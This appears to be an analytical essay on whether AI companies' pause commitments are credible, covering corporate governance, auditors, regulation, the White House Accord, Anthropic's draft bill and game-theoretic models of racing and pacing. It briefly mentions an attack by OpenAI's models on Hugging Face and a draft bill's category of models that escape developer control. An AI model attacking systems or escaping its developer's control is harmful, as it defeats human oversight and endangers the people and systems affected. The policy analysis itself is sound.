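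It is harder to establish who can abolish or override the Trust. Anthropic has described "failsafe" provisions, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. loops found no way to bypass the trustees in the company's pre-offering charter, and presumed that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which is not public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. They have the most to lose from a long pause. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, so the trustees might not seek a pause even if they had the power to impose one.

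The same structure does protect a pause that the founders want, because public shareholders cannot outvote them, however much money the company is losing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. They could defend a pause on those grounds, while directors of an ordinary company would find it harder to justify giving up so much profit. But this duty does not specify when they must pause. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

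### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

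| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Who normally decides whether a model is safe enough | Chief executive and safety officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Special power to hold a model back | Board and Trust must approve a case that depends heavily on marginal risk | Safety committee can halt a release |

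The committee's power over releases would not by itself stop OpenAI from training a more capable model. The committee is also not fully independent. Many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial board too, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI cannot rewrite the agreement alone, but it could ask the state to change it. One observer quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI did so to make a stock-market listing easier.

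OpenAI's history also shows that a formal power may achieve little. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so this was not a failed attempt to pause. But directors who halted a company's main business would face similar pressure from staff and investors, who would have a larger financial reason to resist.

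### Reports from inside

Leaders can also avoid a pause by denying that the trigger has been met, or by quietly continuing. Internal reporting makes this riskier. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the scaling policy to the safety officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The company must investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive unredacted risk reports, which they can compare with the published versions.

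These channels can catch breaches of the policy as written, but if leaders change the policy first, staff have no breach to report. A review of Anthropic's first year under the policy describes a small example. After finding that it had finished one round of tests three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It had a fair reason, which was to avoid rushed and poorer tests, but it still relaxed a deadline it had missed.

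Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, whose careers would not depend on the company. A team from an outside organisation such as METR would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. With this access, the evaluators could notice a threshold approaching months before the company published anything, and leaders would find it hard to hide the evidence or to resume work secretly during a pause.

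Amodei cites a precedent for placing evaluators inside Anthropic: regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. They could report that the company had crossed a threshold, but could not make it stop. They might also soften their criticism to keep their access. Anthropic has not written the arrangement into its scaling policy and could end it, though expelling the evaluators just before a disputed decision would alarm outsiders. Government-required auditors would not depend on the company's permission.

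### Money forfeited on breach

A developer could also deposit money with an outsider and agree to lose the deposit if it fails to pause. Continuing would then cost the developer more when the pause condition is met, and it could not recover the money by rewriting its policy. Anthropic's policy includes no such penalty.

The deposit would have to be very large. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, and its funds at $131 billion. A $1 billion penalty would be less than a week's revenue, and the company could treat it as a fee for continuing. Shares could provide a larger sum. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a block that size would be worth about $75 billion. Anthropic would have a serious reason to keep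 a pause commitment if an outside trustee held such a block and had to give it away when the company broke the commitment.

Most of that loss would fall on shareholders, although the founders would make the decision. A forfeit from the founders' own holdings would put the loss on the people deciding, but they have already pledged to give away 80% of their equity and so have less to lose personally. The recipient also matters, because leaders would mind the money going to a competitor but might not much mind it going to a safety charity they admire.

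Someone must also decide whether the company has broken its promise. If the threshold is as vague as most current ones are, the company could dispute the decision for longer than the pause would have lasted. If the company's own board made the decision, the deposit would offer little more protection than an ordinary promise.

### Who can change the rules

Nearly all these devices share a weakness, which is that the company's leaders may be able to remove them. For example, Anthropic could require the Trust's consent for any change to its scaling policy, which would be stronger than the present duty to consult. But if the board could repeal that requirement by itself, it could do so and then change the policy. Putting the requirement in the company's charter would give shareholders a say in repealing it, but the founders control most shareholder votes. Leaders lose the ability to reverse a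 pause only if someone outside their control can block the reversal.

A device that the leaders can amend still discourages them from reversing a commitment to pause. If they reverse it, they may have to explain themselves in public, win over directors or lose valued staff. These consequences may be enough to make them pause if they would gain only a little by continuing, but they might accept all of them if a pause could last for years while rivals carried on.

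## Enforcement by auditors and governments

Leaders who can undo any promise they make to themselves may still keep a promise to pause if someone outside the company can punish them for breaking it. In the 3-5-4 example, continuing beats pausing by only 1 at the trigger, so any certain penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice. Observers who know about the penalty can then believe the promise, and the developer ends up with 2 instead of 0 without ever incurring the penalty. The developer would gain even if it had to pay for such an enforcer, as long as the price was below 2.

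### What a penalty needs

A penalty just above 1 is enough only if the enforcer detects every violation and acts immediately. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed 4. If the developer also discounts the penalty by half because it would come late, the penalty must exceed 8. The penalty must also be large enough to offset what the developer would lose by pausing when the trigger is reached, which is most for remote thresholds. A fine of 2 would not deter a developer that stood to lose 15 by pausing.

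The enforcer therefore has to observe what the developer is doing. Training happens inside the company, and outsiders who enter by invitation can lose their access. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Hired auditors may also report what their clients want to hear. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors became more truthful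 and the factories polluted less.

The enforcer also needs authority. Most auditors can only report what they find, so somebody else must have the power to fine the developer or order it to stop. A national government has that power only over companies within its jurisdiction, so rivals outside it could continue development.

The speed of enforcement also matters. A developer that expects the race to be decided within a year will not worry much about a fine that arrives after two years of litigation. An order to stop work suits this situation better because it takes away the gain from continuing. Finally, the enforcer must be willing to impose the penalty when the time comes, and officials may be no more resolute than the company.

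### Why developers might want regulation

If a developer is better off with an enforcer, it has a reason to ask for one. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) derive this result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* from a model of two firms building a product, in which one develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist then adapts it to a particular use.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The firms then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Finally, they divide the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

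In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies these formulas to firms that split the revenue equally.

| Rules | Safety after the developer's turn | Final safety | Developer's net gain | Specialist's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
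| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| None, but the firms promise each other 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |

Under the third arrangement, both firms earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe. A promise alone can't achieve this, because once the developer has raised safety to 0.5, the specialist earns more by stopping at 0.75. The developer would then earn less than it would with no agreement, so a developer that expects this won't invest the extra amount. The specialist would gain 0.063 by breaking the agreement, so any larger penalty would deter it if the penalty were certain to be imposed. Laufer and colleagues call the regulation a commitment device for this reason, and they suggest it may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

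In the second row, a weak rule makes the product less safe. Without the rule, a developer that did nothing would end up with a product at 0.25, because the specialist would add only that much. The rule obliges the specialist to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so the developer can spend nothing and still collect its half of the revenue, while the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in this case. But in the simple version of the model, as long as both firms get a share of the revenue, some minimum slightly below the level they would have reached anyway will lower safety if it applies to the specialist alone. A minimum at or above that level cannot lower safety.

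The model contains no pauses and no competing developers, and it assumes penalties strict enough that everyone complies. The first result carries over to pause plans fairly well, because the specialist faces the same kind of temptation as a developer once its pause trigger is met. The second result is more of a warning. If a law made only the companies that sell AI products responsible for catching dangerous capabilities, the developers of the underlying models could leave that work to them. A developer might similarly cut back its own testing once it had to pass a lenient outside audit.

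### What the law could compel by December 2026

Of the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power to halt a model. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a developer facing a pause of several months might prefer the fine, though it would also be defying a regulator in one of its largest markets. The Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore keep a model from European customers but has no clear power to stop a company in California from training one.

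California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes them liable for failing to follow it. This gives a voluntary pause promise some legal force. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about that much every eight minutes. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not let any official order a pause.

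No US federal statute sets a threshold at which a developer must stop, but the executive branch has still found ways to restrain companies. In June 2026, Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the White House was pushing for limits on the two companies' latest models. That month, President Trump also issued an executive order on advanced AI, which depends on developers volunteering their models for government tests before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. By October, however, Conner (2026) described the administration's arrangements as licensing in all but name in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

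An unpublished framework may let officials hold back a dangerous model, but it does little to make a pause plan credible, because rivals, recruits and customers can't plan around a threshold they have never seen. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that few clear limits apply to the government's power to punish AI companies, and worries about the effect on free expression. Officials with that much discretion can stop a company, or decline to stop it, for reasons unrelated to safety.

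Congress could create clearer powers through a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Its sponsors cited the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Models whose weights anyone can download are harder to control. Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026). In practice, nobody can recall the copies people already have.

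### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page text. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

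The text gave no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. No date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

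The Accord could make it easier for outsiders to see that a threshold is approaching, especially at companies that had no external auditor before, but it adds no authority to act on what they see. It sets no level of capability at which a company must pause, and an auditor who finds a serious failure must rely on the company's own directors to correct it. The companies also write the internal standards. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

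### Anthropic's draft bill

Two and a half weeks after the signing, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the risk met three conditions, which Stanciuc (2026) lists in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, it must involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

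To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. No other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

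The requirement that the risk be imminent is probably the greatest obstacle to a pause. A court applying it would seldom order a halt in Karnofsky's grey zone, even though most conditional pause plans are supposed to take effect then. The draft also places the burden of proof on the government, whereas the 2023 version of Anthropic's own policy required the company to have its safeguards ready before continuing.

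Critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override some state laws on frontier AI. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or a licence. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price, which would recreate the conditions in Gujarat. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model even harder to block.

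There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can halt a company's main product without one can use the threat in unrelated disputes. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had already targeted. A bill could still address the concern about abuse by letting an agency suspend a model briefly and then requiring the agency to persuade a judge. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei's second pacing essay, six weeks later, went further than the draft by including the option of blocking models at capability thresholds.

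### Who gains from the rules

George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it, often because the rules keep competitors out. Critics of AI regulation worry about the same thing. A large developer can spread the expense of audits and safety staff over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up facing the same requirements might give up. In response to Amodei's first pacing essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but also insisted that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

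How much a pause would protect leading companies from competition depends on the rule. If a threshold covers only the most capable models, the leading companies have to stop while smaller ones catch up. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position, which makes it attractive to incumbents. It also makes them more likely to follow through, because it removes the main reason a leader gives for not pausing, which is that its rivals would carry on. Licensing and auditing requirements are the most likely to keep newcomers out, unless they apply only above a level of capability that few companies reach.

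Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that a developer's support for regulation is weak evidence about its motives, because companies would want both rules that let them keep mutually beneficial promises and rules that burden their competitors. Whether a company supports a rule is more informative when the company would be the first to fall under it and the penalty is large enough to matter.

### Enforcers who relent

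An enforcer can be time-inconsistent too. Before the trigger, officials want a reputation for strictness because it will make developers pause. If a developer continues anyway, that benefit is gone, and officials have to decide whether to halt a company whose customers, staff and investors will object. Anthropic's investors have included many more voters since it went public. Officials may also fear that a foreign rival would benefit. Much the same pressures tempt the company to break its promise.

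A larger penalty can make this worse. Suppose officials would impose a fine of 2 with 80% probability, but a ruinous fine of 20 with only 4% probability. The expected penalties are 1.6 and 0.8, so only the smaller fine makes the developer in the 3-5-4 example pause. However, officials have more reason than a developer to protect their reputation, because they expect to deal with several companies and many future models.

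In 2003, the European Union faced an unusually clear test of whether an enforcer would carry out its threat. Countries that wanted to share the euro had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Germany feared that others would overspend once they had joined, and at its urging the members adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997. A government that ran an excessive deficit and failed to correct it would face a series of formal steps, ending in fines of up to 0.5% of GDP. The European Commission would recommend each step, but the member states' finance ministers would vote on it.

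By 2003 both Germany and France had deficits of about 4% of GDP. Ministers had already found both deficits excessive and told the two governments to correct them by 2004. That autumn the Commission concluded that neither had done enough. It offered them another year but wanted ministers to issue a formal notice, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November its proposals failed to win the necessary two-thirds of the weighted votes. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but they could vote on each other's. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected, but the ministers put the procedures on hold and accepted promises from both governments to get below 3% in 2005.

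The ministers agreed with the Commission on the new deadline and differed only a little on how much the two governments should cut, but they removed the legal path to a fine. They cited unexpectedly weak growth. This was new information, but anyone who signed a deficit rule in 1997 could foresee that growth would sometimes disappoint. Germany had also designed the rule with other countries in mind and, like the sceptics who sign pause commitments, had not expected to make the sacrifice itself.

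The Commission took the ministers to court. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled their decision to put the procedures on hold, because the Pact did not let them invent their own procedure. But it also held that the Commission could not challenge the ministers' failure to adopt its recommendations, so the court could not make them vote for those recommendations. In 2005 the member states loosened the Pact, giving governments more time and more grounds for leniency.

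This was a dispute between governments, and a government has far more power over a company than finance ministers have over France. The closest parallel is the version of coordinated pausing in which developers enforce an agreement on one another, because each would be judging a rival whose leniency it might later need. The case is also relevant to national regulators if officials come to depend on a few developers for economic growth or military strength.

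The EU tried to correct the weakness with a 2011 reform, under which a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. This shifted the temptation to waive fines to the Commission. When ministers found in 2016 that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and the ministers set them at zero.

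A default can still make relenting more visible. Under a licensing law, a developer could not cross a threshold without approval, so an official who wanted to let it continue would have to sign the approval and answer for it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the official could let the developer continue just by not going to court.

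## Pausing when rivals can see and respond

A developer that breaks a pause might escape a fine and still regret it, because its rivals can speed up in response. In the 3-5-4 example, the developer loses 5 by pausing, presumably in large part because its rivals keep developing. If they paused too and the loss fell below 4, the developer would pause without a promise or a regulator. For that to work, the rivals must prefer a joint pause to a race and notice cheating while they can still respond.

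### Two firms and a moving threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In its model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further past it.

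Until then, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ and a rival with capability *A*ⱼ earns

profit = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. Firms that race always develop at full speed. Firms that pace advance at speed *g* when they are level with each other at the threshold, so they never pass it. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual risk, which may rise.

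| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

A firm that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − g. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both prefer the race, even though it may destroy them. The second cutoff is higher because a firm whose rival races regardless suffers the harm from the rival's progress either way, so slowing down would mean giving up the full (1 − g)α. Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing alone, since the risk depends on the more capable firm.

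Suppose the unit of time in one of their numerical examples is ten years. Racing then raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. The effective hazard is 9% a year, between the cutoffs of 5% and 10%. If both firms are at the threshold, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit to each and racing about 3.45, so both would rather pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 3.40, less than if it had raced from the start. Each firm should therefore pace if it expects the other to pace in response, and race otherwise.

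A public pause plan is probably most useful in this middle range, because a rival can learn from it what to expect and neither firm has to act against its interests when the time comes. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can then keep pacing if each threatens to race forever after either one stops. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The promise to pace is time-consistent because breaking it would start a race that leaves the firm worse off.

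Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms have less to gain by racing. If the threshold rose at 90% of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2% a year. Delay makes a pause harder because models already above the threshold stay dangerous while the firms wait for safety research to catch up. With a constant hazard of 9% a year, the same formulas imply that two equally advanced firms would wait only if catching up took less than about fifteen months. Otherwise both would race on, although both would have preferred never to pass the threshold.

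The firms in this model care only about profits. With a hazard of 4% a year, both would choose to race, and better information about each other would not change that. The public might find the same risk intolerable, which is a reason for a regulator to step in even when competition isn't forcing the firms to race.

### What rivals cannot see

So far each firm has always known how capable its rival is. In practice, developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a model becomes public, starts to earn money and creates risk. A firm can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which it keeps even if the rival responds at once.

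Their formula gives the longest lag at which the firms will still pace. The table applies it to the example above, assuming the hazard is constant once a firm passes the threshold.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 4% | None, because both firms prefer racing |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 11% | Any length |

With these illustrative numbers, secrecy does the most harm when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A few months' head start could tempt a firm that thinks the danger is moderate, but not one that expects a race to end in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would have to inform rivals too, because reporting only to the company's own board would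 not shorten the lag.

### Do the companies want to stop?

Holden Karnofsky disagrees with the many people concerned about AI who think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both stopped. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that too many of the companies simply want to race. In his view, some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept a chance of destroying the world for a chance at the most successful business of all time. If Anthropic slowed down, he expected them to say, "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning". He thought that even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly. In February 2026 he repeated that the situation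 was not a prisoner's dilemma, though he allowed that this could change.

The imagined cheer from rivals is weak evidence for Karnofsky's view, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma is also delighted when the other stops. His view depends on whether the rivals would prefer a world in which everyone stopped, and he relies on his judgement of what they believe to decide that.

People inside the companies have since described their position differently. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.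 In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would provide much-needed time but that nobody was willing to stop alone. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

This is limited evidence against the idea that the leading companies are full of people who see no reason to slow down. The signatories asked for the option to slow down later, not for a pause now, and signing required little of them. A company can also sincerely want that option and still disagree with its rivals about when to use it.

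Karnofsky could also be right about the race even if he is wrong about most of the companies in it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing, so one capable developer that sees little danger is enough to end it. The disagreement matters in practice because companies that want to stop mainly need assurance that the others will stop too, while a company that wants to race has to be persuaded that the danger is real or compelled to stop.

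### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Even people who agree about a danger may fail to avoid it if they don't know where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, everybody lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

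Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the threshold would be drawn at random from between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, after they had contributed. The experimenters also varied whether players knew the size of the loss, which made no significant difference. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, a single player had contributed far less than promised. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 contributed so little that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost. The groups that did not know the threshold had proposed higher targets than those that did, but they bought only about half as many chips.

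*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) varied the threshold's range while keeping its average at 150.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
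| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Their theory predicted the break between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. If the range is *R* chips wide, each extra chip within it reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R*. This is more than €0.95 only if *R* is below 15.8. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made players much more likely to keep their pledges, but no group avoided the loss.

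Better tests of AI models might therefore do little for cooperation until they locate the danger quite precisely. METR's estimate of research acceleration is so wide that developers are probably a long way from that point. The comparison with AI is loose, however. The students played once for small sums and could not respond to a cheat, whereas developers can watch each other and adjust. In other respects the students had an easier task. They all accepted that the loss was real, and *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier studies of this kind gave players known probabilities. Cooperation suffers even more when players don't know the odds, although it helps if some of them signal early that they will contribute. Students could also make up for someone who gave too little, but careful developers can't cancel the risk from a reckless one at the frontier by holding back more.

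*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

Uncertainty about where danger begins remains even after people agree on an exact number. In 2009 governments agreed to keep global warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts that were almost certain to miss the target. They had set a precise limit but still didn't know where nature's limit was. A developer's published threshold has the same weakness if the only punishment for crossing it is a possible disaster. The threshold can do more if rivals punish the crossing, because everyone can see when an agreed line is crossed and rivals then know when to respond, even if the real danger begins somewhere else.

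### A pause between countries

When the rivals are countries, one that hides a research programme may also gain military and political power over the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either can secretly break the agreement. Gan gives them these illustrative payoffs.

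| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. The countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Gan chose these values for illustration, and those for survival and control are not based on evidence.

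This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs a threat. If inspectors discover that the follower is cheating, the leader can restart its own research. The threat is credible because the leader gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait. Restarting recovers the leader's share of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but adds 0.8 in development costs and risk to its survival.

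A follower that cheats gets 3.2, or 1.0 if it is caught in time. A 32% chance of being caught lowers the expected payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as from complying. That threshold is surprisingly low, but it works only if the follower makes the same calculation. At that detection rate, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Inspectors have to catch the follower before it overtakes the leader, which gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. More intensive monitoring can keep the chance of detection at 32%, but it costs more, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

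| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and after month 18.9 cooperation is worth less than that. The capability gap between the two countries is the same as on the first day, but there is less time left to respond. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last until month 10.9. Halving the price of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin with monitoring at its original price.

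These dates depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader during the pause, but the leader would restart on schedule in month 36 and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, this kind of cheating would gain the follower little.

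A very dangerous race creates a different problem because it makes the leader's threat to restart time-inconsistent. In the scenario from which Gan takes several of the model's figures, a race has about an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. At the original price of monitoring, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

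Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but can undermine it in Gan's. This is mainly because a country that advances alone in Gan's model wins all the strategic control, which can be worth a considerable risk of catastrophe.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually cover nearly every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for somebody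 else to catch up.

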